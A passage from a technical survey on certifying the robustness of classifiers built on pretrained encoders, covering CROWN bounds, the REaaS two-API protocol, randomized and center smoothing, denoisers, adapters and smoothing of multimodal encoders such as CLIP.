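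Even without convolutions, the Babel bound limits how many atoms can be active. At the synthetic dictionary's coherence of 0.054, the simpler bound (s − 1)·μ reaches 1 at s = 20. The true η_s may be well below 1 for larger s, but there is no practical way to verify this for a particular large dictionary.

Sparse coding is also slow, which Szeghy and colleagues describe as a long-standing problem. An ordinary encoder needs one pass per input, while a Lasso encoder has to solve an optimization problem, and training has to differentiate through many solver iterations. Fast approximations exist, but the stability lemma doesn't apply to them unless we also bound their error on every perturbed input.

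A single dictionary applied to raw pixels is also a much simpler encoder than the deep networks that make linear probing accurate. Adding layers makes errors accumulate again, and combining the layers into one problem has so far required a generative model. Applying sparse coding to the features of a network such as DINOv3 wouldn't help either, because the certificate would then apply to changes in those features. Extending it to changes in the photograph would still require a stability bound for DINOv3 itself.

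## How can a user certify through an encoder held by someone else?

All the stability bounds so far require the encoder's weights, which a client of an encoder service doesn't have. The client can use feature vectors from the provider's API to train a head and compute R_F, but can't tell from those vectors how far a perturbation of the input could move them.

Users can also download encoders from online repositories such as Hugging Face, as *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) describes. They can then compute stability bounds for those encoders themselves. For encoders offered as a service, Qu and colleagues proposed REaaS (robust encoder as a service), in which the provider computes the encoder's part of the certificate.

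### The cost of certifying from outside

Ordinary verifiers need the encoder's weights because they track how a perturbation spreads from one layer to the next. Randomized smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, because it takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. But each noisy copy requires another query to the encoder service. Qu and colleagues give 10,000 queries per test input as typical, and used 100,000 in their main experiments. Smoothing also works best if the head trains on noisy inputs, with new noise in every pass, so training for 25 passes takes 25 queries per training input.

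Using fewer queries reduces the certified radii. On CIFAR-10, smoothing the whole pipeline gave an average certified radius of 0.157 with 100,000 noisy copies and 0.091 with 100. Training the head without noise reduced the average from 0.157 to 0.106. *RRISE* (2026) reduces computation at test time with a second model that predicts the smoothed classifier's confidence. After a correction for prediction error, one pass through this model gives a radius at a chosen confidence level. Training such a model through an encoder service would still take many queries.

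### The two-API protocol

REaaS adds a second API to the one that returns features. Certifying a test input x takes three steps:

1. The client sends x to the first API and receives φ(x).
2. The client computes R_F for its own head.
3. The client sends x and R_F to the second API, which returns a radius R.

The provider guarantees that any input change smaller than R moves the features by less than R_F, so R is a certified radius for the whole classifier. The provider doesn't need to know the client's head or classes, so the same API works for every client.

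Qu and colleagues gave the client a head with two hidden layers of 256 units. To find R_F, they used either the CROWN verifier or smoothing in feature space. Smoothing there takes no extra queries, because the client adds the noise to a feature vector it already has. The same is true in training, so each training input needs only one query.

A linear head needs no verifier, because the pairwise formula gives R_F exactly. The formula can also give a larger radius than CROWN as Qu and colleagues apply it. Their method compares the winning class's lowest possible score with each rival's highest possible score. In the earlier three-class example, A scores 3 and B scores 1, and both weight vectors have length 1. Moving the features by 1 could lower A's score to 2 or raise B's to 2, so this comparison certifies a radius of only 1. The true R_F is 1.414, because no single move of length 1 does both.

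### The provider's binary search

The second API searches for the largest radius r at which the feature shift S(r) stays below R_F. Since S(r) is too hard to compute exactly, the provider uses a stability bound instead. The search starts with the range 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If the bound at that radius is below R_F, the search continues in the upper half of the range; otherwise, it continues in the lower half. After 14 rounds, the range is narrower than 0.001.

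The API returns the lower end of the final range, which is either 0 or a radius that passed the test. A loose bound may cause the search to reject a safe radius, which makes the returned radius smaller but never invalid. The provider recomputes the bound for each ball it tests, so it can use local bounds without choosing a region in advance.

### Bounding the feature shift layer by layer

The bounds come from CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced for whole classifiers. CROWN finds two linear functions of the input, one that stays below a given feature throughout the ball and one that stays above it. Linear functions are useful here because their extremes over a ball have a simple formula. The largest value of a·x′ + d within ℓ2 distance r of x is

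a·x + d + r‖a‖₂.

The encoder's ReLU units are the obstacle. Suppose the value z entering a unit stays between l and u throughout the ball. If l is at least 0, the unit outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Otherwise its output lies below the line

u(z − l) / (u − l),

which joins the two ends of the graph. It also lies above both z and 0, and CROWN uses z as the lower line if u is at least as large as −l, and 0 if not.

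CROWN bounds a feature from above by working backward from the feature to the input. It replaces each unit with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, it makes the opposite choices. CROWN finds l and u the same way, starting with the first layer.

For example, consider an encoder with one input and one feature,

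φ(t) = ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t).

Suppose the input is t = 0.5, where the feature is 1, and R_F = 0.4. To test radius 1, we let t range from −0.5 to 1.5. The first unit then outputs t + 1, and the second lies between t and 0.75t + 0.375, so their difference, the feature, lies between 0.25t + 0.625 and 1. The lower bound is smallest at t = −0.5, where it equals 0.5, so the feature moves by at most 0.5. This bound is exact because φ(−0.5) = 0.5. If we had tracked only the range of each unit, we would have bounded the feature between −1 and 2.5.

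Starting from the range 0 to 2, the search proceeds as follows.

| Round | Radius tested | Bound on feature shift | Below 0.4? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | yes | 0.75 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.375 | yes | 0.875 to 1 |

The API would return 0.875 at this point, and further rounds would approach the true radius of 0.9. The encoder's global Lipschitz constant is 1, which certifies only a radius of 0.4, and the product of its layers' norms is 2, which certifies 0.2.

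An encoder with many features needs one more step. If CROWN shows that feature i changes by at least L_i and at most U_i (L_i is usually negative), then

S(r) ≤ √( Σ max(L_i², U_i²) ).

This formula allows every feature to reach its extreme at the same time, which may be impossible. If an encoder rotates an input with 256 coordinates, each feature can change by r, so the formula gives √256 · r = 16r, although the feature vector moves only as far as the input does. The certified radius would then be a sixteenth of the true one. The provider could avoid this loss by also computing r times the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is exact for a rotation, and using the smaller of the two bounds.

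### Pretraining with a spectral-norm term

The protocol works with any encoder, but the radii are useful only if the bounds on the feature shift are small. Qu and colleagues therefore changed how the provider trains the encoder. They started with MoCo, a method that learns from unlabeled images. MoCo makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping and recoloring it, and trains the encoder to give them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. To MoCo's loss they added

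λ · ‖T₁‖ · ‖T₂‖ · … · ‖Tₙ‖,

where T₁ to Tₙ are the encoder's linear layers, ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ lowers accuracy on unaltered images but makes certified accuracy fall more slowly as the perturbation grows. The average certified radius therefore rises with λ at first and then falls.

They estimated the norms with ten steps of the power method per batch. An underestimate can't invalidate a certificate here, because the estimates only guide training and CROWN computes the bounds.

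The encoder can also lower the penalty without becoming more robust, by shrinking all its features. This reduces the product, but MoCo commonly compares feature vectors by angle, so its loss doesn't change, and neither does the certified radius. The penalty's value is therefore a poor measure of success, and the certified radii have to be checked directly.

### Radii and query counts

Qu and colleagues pretrained encoders on Tiny-ImageNet and trained clients' heads on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another ten-class photograph dataset. They compared their method with ordinary MoCo and with RoCL, which includes adversarial examples in pretraining. The table gives average certified radii in ℓ2.

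| Client's dataset | Method for R_F | MoCo | RoCL | MoCo with spectral-norm term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CROWN | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.138 |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothing | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.171 |
| SVHN | CROWN | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.258 |
| SVHN | smoothing | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.275 |
| STL-10 | CROWN | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.090 |
| STL-10 | smoothing | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.143 |

The spectral-norm term increased the radii by a factor of 8 to 29, while RoCL barely changed them. Training against attacks may make an encoder harder to fool, but it doesn't make CROWN's bounds small. This also applies to newer defenses of this type, such as *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), which uses a single round of adversarial fine-tuning for all downstream tasks.

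An encoder pretrained on STL-10 gave similar results, with average radii of 0.173 on CIFAR-10 and 0.278 on SVHN when the client used smoothing. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average was 0.033. The CIFAR-10 averages are all below 0.22, the size of the change when every pixel value moves by one step.

REaaS needs one query per training input instead of 25. For each test input, it needs two queries instead of 10,000, a 5,000-fold reduction, or 50,000-fold with the 100,000 noisy copies used in the main experiments. The provider's computing time per CIFAR-10 test image fell from 74 seconds to about one.

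With the new pretraining, REaaS also gave larger certified radii than smoothing the whole pipeline with an ordinary MoCo encoder. The smoothed pipeline's radii averaged 0.157 on CIFAR-10, 0.226 on SVHN and 0.134 on STL-10. With the same ordinary encoder, REaaS achieved only 0.020, 0.011 and 0.015, so its advantage in radius depends on the new pretraining. If the provider keeps an existing encoder, REaaS saves a great many queries but gives radii roughly 8 to 20 times smaller.

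Qu and colleagues also measured how much smaller the radii are when a client doesn't have the encoder's weights. Running CROWN on the encoder and head together, which requires the weights, gave average radii of 0.157 on CIFAR-10, 0.286 on SVHN and 0.102 on STL-10. The REaaS radii were 10% to 12% smaller. A client with a linear head could reduce this gap by sending the provider its weight differences, so that the provider could bound each score difference directly, but this would reveal the head.

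The average radii are hard to interpret without accuracies. Qu and colleagues define the average over correctly classified inputs, but their appendix equates it with the area under the certified accuracy curve, which counts each misclassified input as 0. If 60% of predictions are correct and their average radius is 0.3, the first definition gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.18. The paper plots certified accuracy but doesn't tabulate it. In the plots, REaaS has higher certified accuracy than whole-pipeline smoothing at small perturbation sizes, and the gap narrows as the size increases.

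Image size also affects the average radii. When Qu and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 and the provider shrank them back for the encoder, the average radius from CROWN rose from 0.138 to 0.303. Most of this increase comes from the change of scale, because the size of a one-step change to every pixel value also doubles, from 0.22 to 0.43.

The protocol also works for text, where the second API returns the number of words an attacker can replace with synonyms without changing the prediction. This number averaged about 2.5 with an encoder trained on short film reviews and a linear (logistic regression) head trained on longer ones.

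### Trusting the provider

The client has to trust the radius that the second API returns. A provider could make a mistake, run the calculation on a different encoder, or make up a number. The client can look for an input change smaller than R that moves the features by R_F or more, which would prove the radius false, but failing to find one doesn't prove the radius correct. A certificate also lapses if the provider updates the encoder.

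Cryptography could remove some of the need for trust. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) presents PANDA, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. The model's owner runs CROWN, publishes a commitment that fixes the weights and the results of each step without disclosing them, and then proves that each step is correct for the committed weights. For a ReLU unit, the proof shows that the upper line meets the graph at l and u, which is enough because ReLU is convex. Sigmoid and similar functions need checks at four points.

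On a 2.9-million-parameter network for handwritten digits, PANDA took 226 seconds to produce a proof and about 10 seconds to check it, while CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds. Zhong and colleagues tested classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations, but PANDA can prove any set of linear bounds on a network's outputs. An encoder provider could therefore prove bounds on each feature, and the client could calculate the feature shift from them. The client would also need proof that the API returning the features uses the same committed weights as the proof of the bounds.

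PANDA's proofs cover a version of the network that uses rounded integers. Zhong and colleagues checked only by experiment that the results carry over to the original network. Their implementation used simpler cryptographic components that do not hide the weights. They estimate that versions that hide them would increase proving time by a small constant factor.

Clients may also want to keep their inputs private, since REaaS sends raw images to the provider. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan et al., 2026) describes SecureCROWN, in which the two parties compute CROWN's bounds together. Each party splits its private numbers into two random-looking shares and gives one share to the other party. In the paper's tests, SecureCROWN always reached the same verdict as ordinary CROWN and took 0.1 to 200 seconds. For the largest network, which had ten layers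 of 200 units, certifying one image required exchanging 604 megabytes, after preparing 31 gigabytes of random data. The security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol, so SecureCROWN doesn't protect a client from a dishonest provider.

Providers worry that the second API might help someone copy the encoder. Qu and colleagues tested this by adding its radii to an existing copying attack. CIFAR-10 classifiers built on the copied encoders were 59.4% to 63.4% accurate with the radii and 62.3% accurate without them, so the radii helped this attack little.

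### Larger encoders

The encoder in the REaaS image experiments had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with about 550,000 parameters. Larger encoders make CROWN slower and less precise. Its running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the widest layer's size, so doubling both multiplies the time by 32. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core, but each REaaS query repeats the calculation about 14 times.

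The bounds lose precision because errors build up from layer to layer. A loose bound at one layer widens the range between l and u at the next, so more ReLU units might switch on or off within the ball, and the lines around each unit move farther apart. On the ten-layer network that Song and colleagues tested, CROWN certified 28 of 52 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of an 8-bit step.

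Transformers are harder still because of attention and layer normalization. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) carries bounds through pretrained transformers on the scale of the language models BERT-tiny and GPT-2. It keeps the bounds from growing without limit by using the fact that layer normalization fixes the total size of its output. With d entries, no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value before the learned rescaling. For d = 768, each entry stays between about −27.7 and 27.7, however deep the network is. But this limit is the same for every perturbation size, and the REaaS search requires a bound that falls below R_F as the radius shrinks, so the rest of the calculation would have to supply that bound.

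A provider could avoid these difficulties by offering a 1-Lipschitz encoder, which needs no second API. Clients would still have to trust that the encoder was 1-Lipschitz. Such networks can be far larger than the REaaS encoder, since LipNeXt has two billion parameters.

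## Can random noise supply the stability that the encoder lacks?

Randomized smoothing works with any encoder, including transformers that have no useful Lipschitz bound. It replaces the classifier with one that combines the results for many noisy copies of the input. The combined output changes slowly even where the encoder's output changes abruptly. But each certificate takes thousands of encoder runs and has a small chance of being wrong.

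### Certifying by vote

The basic method treats the encoder and head as a single classifier. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats. The smoothed classifier's prediction is the class that noise makes most likely. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

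R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) is also a certified radius whenever p_A is above one half. With σ = 0.5, this radius is 0.64 when p_A is 0.9 and 1.16 when p_A is 0.99.

The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes when the input moves by δ, among all those that give the top class probability p_A at x. Cohen and colleagues show that it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. After the move, its top class has probability

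Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half while ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Nothing in the argument restricts the original classifier. Because a linear classifier attains this limit, the probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius.

We cannot calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. They allow a 0.1% chance that the bound, and therefore the radius, is too large. The number of copies limits the radius even if the classifier assigns every copy to the same class.

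| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

On 500 ImageNet photographs, their smoothed ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3, using the best σ for each radius. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

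Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because no class was clearly ahead. The certificate applies to an ideal classifier that knows the exact class probabilities, while the working classifier only estimates them. Near the edge of the certified ball, the top two classes may almost tie, so an attacker could make the working classifier abstain there, although it would rarely give a wrong class.

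### Averaging the encoder's output

To keep the encoder and head separate, we can smooth the encoder alone. The smoothed encoder returns the average feature vector under input noise,

φ̄(x) = E[φ(x + ε)],

where E denotes the average over the noise ε. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, bounded its Lipschitz constant for feature vectors of length 1. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, covered feature vectors of length at most B.

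To derive the bound, suppose x moves in a direction u of length 1. This shifts the bell curve that generates the noisy copies. The probability density at x + ε changes at a rate equal to the density times (ε·u)/σ², so the smoothed features change at the rate

(1/σ²) · E[φ(x + ε)(ε·u)].

The formula has no derivative of φ, so the encoder may be as steep as we like, or even discontinuous. Since φ never has length above B, the rate is at most (B/σ²) · E|ε·u|. The number ε·u is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Therefore

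L ≤ (B/σ) · √(2/π).

With B = 1 and σ = 0.5, L is at most 1.60. If R_F = 0.40 at the smoothed features, the certified radius is 0.40/1.60 = 0.25. Dividing every feature vector by its length before averaging ensures that B = 1. The bound on L doesn't depend on the number of pixels or features.

No smaller constant works for every encoder. Suppose an encoder has one feature, which equals B when the input t is positive and −B otherwise. The smoothed feature is B(2Φ(t/σ) − 1), whose slope at zero is (B/σ)√(2/π).

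The slope is smaller away from zero, which makes the Lipschitz constant pessimistic for larger movements. Wu and colleagues prove that an input change of size r moves the smoothed features by at most 2B(2Φ(r/2σ) − 1). Comparing this with R_F gives a certified radius of

2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + R_F/(4B)).

A linear head without constants allows a larger radius, because we can bound each score difference directly. If u is now the weight difference between two classes divided by its length, then (1 + u·φ/B)/2 always lies between 0 and 1, and the classes tie where its average is one half. Cohen and colleagues cite a later theorem that Φ⁻¹ of such an average has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The certified radius is therefore

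σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + R_F/(2B)).

For B = 1 and σ = 0.5, the formulas compare as follows.

| R_F | Lipschitz constant | Bound of Wu and colleagues | Direct bound on score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.262 |
| 0.80 | 0.501 | 0.524 | 0.641 |

Voting gives the same radius, 0.641, when p_A = 0.9. With two classes, voting is the same as averaging a single feature that equals 1 for one class and −1 for the other. R_F is then 2p_A − 1 = 0.8, and the direct bound reduces to Cohen and colleagues' formula.

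To guarantee an input radius, the noise has to be added to the input. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a smoothing certificate holds in the space where the noise is added, so adding noise to the features certifies robustness only to changes in the features.

### Sampling error and the new encoder

The user can only estimate φ̄(x), by averaging the features of n noisy copies. If the estimate is within t of the true average, R_F at the true average is at least the measured R_F minus t. This is the same as subtracting t·‖w_c − w_j‖ from each pairwise margin. Wu and colleagues show that the error exceeds t with probability at most

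(k + 1) · exp(−3nt² / (8B²)),

where k is the number of features. Suppose the encoder has 512 features of total length at most 1, and we accept a 0.1% chance of error. With σ = 0.5 and a measured R_F of 0.40, the radii are as follows.

| Noisy copies | Allowance for error | Remaining R_F | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.187 | 0.213 | 0.133 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.341 | 0.214 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.381 | 0.239 |

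The head now acts on a different encoder, so its accuracy and R_F at the original features no longer apply. If noise scatters the feature vectors, their average is short. For example, if half the noisy copies have features (1, 0) and half (0, 1), the average has length 0.71. If the head has no constant terms, all classes tie at the zero vector, so R_F cannot exceed the length of φ̄(x). The certified radius, R_F divided by the Lipschitz constant, therefore cannot exceed about 1.25σ.

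For a linear head, the score of the averaged features equals the average of the noisy scores. Training the head on noisy inputs therefore prepares it for the smoothed encoder. The user also needs to store only one averaged vector per input to certify any number of heads.

### Certifying classes with only a few examples

Pautov and colleagues applied the smoothed encoder to few-shot classification, in which each new class has one or a few labeled examples. Their classifier averages the features of each class's examples to get a prototype, then assigns an input to the class with the nearest prototype. This is a linear head, because the prototype c_k that minimizes ‖z − c_k‖² for an input's features z also maximizes 2c_k·z − ‖c_k‖², which is linear in z up to a constant.

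The distance from the smoothed features z to the boundary between the nearest prototype c₁ and another prototype c_k is

(‖z − c_k‖² − ‖z − c₁‖²) / (2‖c_k − c₁‖).

The printed version, which also appears in the paper's algorithm, squares the length in the denominator. This doubles the computed distance when the prototypes are 0.5 apart, so it can produce a false certificate. The paper also considers only the two nearest prototypes. Suppose z = 0 on a line with prototypes at −0.5, −0.6 and 0.7. The two nearest prototypes are equidistant from −0.55, but the prototypes at −0.5 and 0.7 are equidistant from 0.1, which is much closer to z. Taking the smallest distance over all rival prototypes, with the corrected denominator, makes the certificate valid.

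Sampling error also makes the squared distance from a sampled average to a prototype too large on average. Pautov and colleagues avoid this by computing two averages from separate sets of noisy copies, subtracting the prototype from each, and taking the dot product. The errors in the two averages are independent, so they add nothing to the dot product on average.

The paper's experiments used a small convolutional encoder and 500 images from each of three datasets, including one of bird species. With σ = 1, the classifier abstained on 1.2% to 3.8% of images. Computing a certificate took 0.04 seconds with 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. The paper plots certified accuracy but doesn't list the values in a table, and the curves may be wrong if the code follows the printed formula.

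### Using a center instead of an average

The Lipschitz bound for averaging depends on B because a few extreme feature vectors can move the average. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. Extreme outputs don't affect this center, so the features don't need a bounded length.

To certify input changes of size r, we draw a ball around the center with a radius T large enough to contain slightly more than Φ(r/σ) of the noisy outputs, or about 84% when r = σ. By the same argument as for voting, this ball still contains more than half of the outputs after any input change of size r. The smallest ball that contains half of the outputs at the new input therefore has a radius of at most T. Since one ball contains more than half of the new outputs and the other contains at least half, they must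 overlap, so their centers are at most 2T apart.

Finding the smallest ball can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the bound on the movement to 3T. For a classifier with a linear head, 3T is a stability bound, so the prediction cannot change if 3T is below R_F.

The center smoothing bound can be much smaller than the averaging bound when noise changes the encoder's features only slightly. With B = 1, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the Lipschitz constant allows the averaged features to move by up to 0.80. If 90% of the noisy feature vectors are within 0.1 of the center, center smoothing limits the movement to 0.30.

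Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on structured outputs such as images and boxes around faces, not on linear heads. In the median case across 50 photographs of faces, they certified that the detector's box would keep at least 80% overlap with the original under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5. Each certificate had a 1% chance of error. The experiments typically used 10,000 noisy copies to find the center and up to a million to certify it, and took one to three minutes per example.

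### Making pretrained encoders tolerate the noise

Smoothing gives a valid certificate for any encoder, but the radius is useful only if the features remain informative when noise is added. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 224 × 224 color photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), smoothed classifiers often perform poorly because the original classifier is not robust to Gaussian noise. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images for this reason.

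If the encoder must stay fixed, we can denoise each noisy copy before encoding it. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoising network in front of a pretrained classifier and certifies the combination by a vote over the noisy copies. The denoiser counts as part of the classifier in the proof, so a poor denoiser makes the certified radius smaller but still valid.

They trained the denoiser to reconstruct the clean image and then to preserve the classifier's prediction for it. Preserving the prediction requires gradients from the classifier. When those were unavailable, they used other classifiers as substitutes. This let them certify commercial image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, though it requires a query for every noisy copy, which REaaS avoids. The table gives certified accuracies for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

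| Version | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no denoiser | 4% | 0% |
| Frozen, denoiser trained with substitute classifiers | 31% | 12% |
| Frozen, denoiser trained with the classifier itself | 33% | 14% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 52% | 39% |

A denoiser recovered much of the certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but only slightly more than a third at radius 1. Using substitute classifiers worked almost as well as having access to the real one.

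In *Certifying Adapters*, Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024) correct the features instead of the image. A small network, the adapter, takes the noisy image and produces a vector that they add to the frozen encoder's features. They train the adapter and linear head together on noisy images, then certify by vote. Adding up several adapters, each trained at a different noise level, lets one encoder handle a range of noise.

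On CIFAR-10, their best version had certified accuracies of 75.0% at radius 0.5 and 65.1% at radius 1, compared with 62.8% and 41.2% for the best of the other methods they tested. Those results don't show what an adapter can do for an ordinary encoder, because the frozen network had already been trained for robustness. The adapter was also the convolutional part of ResNet-18, itself a complete image network, and may account for much of the accuracy. The framework can also use encoders trained only on clean images, and for vision transformers Deng and colleagues used much smaller adapters.

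### Smoothing the encoders of multimodal models

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, applied the averaged encoder to CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, large encoders that match images with text. Their certificate limits how far the smoothed features can turn away from the clean features φ(x). It uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors of length 1. Let q be the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean features, and let S = (1 + q)/2. After any input change of size r, the cosine similarity between the smoothed features and φ(x) is at least

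2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1,

provided Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than r/σ. For example, if q = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the similarity stays above 0.56 for any perturbation of size 0.25.

A head that compares features with fixed unit class vectors turns this into a guarantee about predictions. Xia and colleagues show that the prediction stays the same if the similarity remains above a threshold, which in our notation is √(1 − R_F²), with R_F measured at the clean features. If R_F = 0.6, the threshold is 0.8, and with q = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 0.18.

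This method protects the features against changes in every direction, which can waste part of the margin. Suppose the noise shortens the average feature vector to 0.9 times the length of the clean one without changing its direction. R_F at the smoothed features is then 0.54, and bounding the score differences directly gives a radius of 0.37, about twice the radius from this method.

Xia and colleagues left the encoders frozen but added a denoiser before them and a small correcting network after them. At σ = 0.5, these additions increased the average radius within which the similarity stayed above 0.5. CLIP's average rose from 0.101 to 0.455, SigLIP 2's from 0.134 to 0.514, and EVA-CLIP's from 0.009 to 0.363. These figures come from 2,500 photographs in 50 ImageNet classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

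They then trained a one-layer head for the 50 classes and compared the method with voting on the same encoders. The table gives certified accuracies.

| Encoder | Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | averaged features | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| CLIP | vote | 73.3% | 53.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | averaged features | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | vote | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | averaged features | 71.3% | 57.3% |
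| EVA-CLIP | vote | 71.0% | 54.5% |

The comparison is slightly biased toward averaging. Xia and colleagues used a lower confidence bound for the vote but the sampled value of S for the averaged features, so the radii for averaging are estimates, not certificates. A standard correction for 10,000 samples would reduce S from 0.95 to about 0.93 and shorten the radius by about 0.08.

Matching photographs to captions was much harder. SigLIP 2 chose a correct caption for 67.7% of images without smoothing. With smoothing at σ = 0.25, its certified accuracy was 27.3% at radius 0.125 and 16.0% at radius 0.5. Many captions have similar meanings, so the margins between them are small.

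Xia and colleagues also smoothed the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Under the strongest attack they tried, smoothing raised its accuracy on an image classification task from 3.8% to 87.2%, with only eight noisy copies per image. This result shows robustness only to the attacks they tested, because the certificate doesn't cover the language model that turns the features into text.

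Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certify these models by taking a vote over their answers to noisy copies of the image. A second model sorts the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the usual formula then gives a certified radius for changes to the image. With two classes, the certificate remains valid even if the second model mislabels some answers, as long as its error rate is the same for both classes and below one half.

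### Reducing the number of noisy copies

Seferis and colleagues also show that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can reduce the radius only slightly. If 90% of votes go to the top class, cutting the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000 shortens the radius by only about 12%. The radius shrinks more for inputs on which nearly every vote agrees, because the small sample then limits it. Other methods stop sampling once the radius is precise enough, or use fewer copies for easy inputs.

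*RRISE*, described earlier, moves the sampling to training time and uses a separate set of calibration images to correct its second model's predictions. It replaces up to 10,000 noisy evaluations with one pass and keeps certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of that achieved by ordinary sampling. Preparing the second model takes so much computation that the method saves time only after about 100,000 inputs.

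In ordinary smoothing, the error probability applies to every input, even one an attacker chose, but in *RRISE* it applies only to inputs drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker's image does not come from that source, so the second model could misclassify it and still output a positive radius.

### Smoothing compared with deterministic bounds

A deterministic bound requires the encoder's weights and usually a special architecture or training method, while smoothing only requires that we can run the encoder and, if we average its features, that they are bounded. For features of length 1 and σ = 0.25, the smoothed encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most 3.2, even if the best proved bound for the original encoder is in the thousands.

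Smoothing typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 runs per certificate, whereas a 1-Lipschitz encoder needs one and gives a certain guarantee. If each smoothing certificate has a 0.1% error probability, a user who certifies 1,000 inputs will get at most one false radius on average.

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies larger radii. The smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 reaches a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt in 2026, although the 2019 figure was measured on only 500 images. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reaches 55.8% at a radius of about 0.42. It probably beats the original smoothed classifiers, for which Salman and colleagues list 59% at radius 0.25 and 45% at radius 0.5. However, the adapters of Deng and colleagues reach 75.0% at radius 0.5, well above LipNeXt's accuracy at the smaller radius.

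## Is it still a guarantee if the encoder's stability is only estimated?

A radius based on an estimate of the encoder's stability is not guaranteed, because a certificate needs an upper limit on the feature shift, and attacks and sampled gradients provide only lower limits. If an attack on the encoder moves the features by 0.3, the largest possible shift is at least 0.3, and a better attack might reach 0.5. Similarly, the local Lipschitz constant is the greatest steepness anywhere in the region, and the steepest point in a sample may be much less steep.

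Underestimating the encoder's stability constant makes the claimed radius too large. If R_F = 0.4 and the true constant is 4, the certified radius is 0.1. An estimate of 2 would double it to 0.2, and an input change of 0.15 might then alter a prediction we declared safe.

Taking more samples helps, but we still don't know how much we have missed. The function in the earlier example rises from 0 to 1 between t = 1 and t = 1.02 and is flat elsewhere. If we measure its slope at 100 random points between −2 and 2, there is a 61% chance that every point lands on a flat part. We would then estimate the largest slope as 0, when it is actually 50. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the steep parts can fill a far smaller share of the region.

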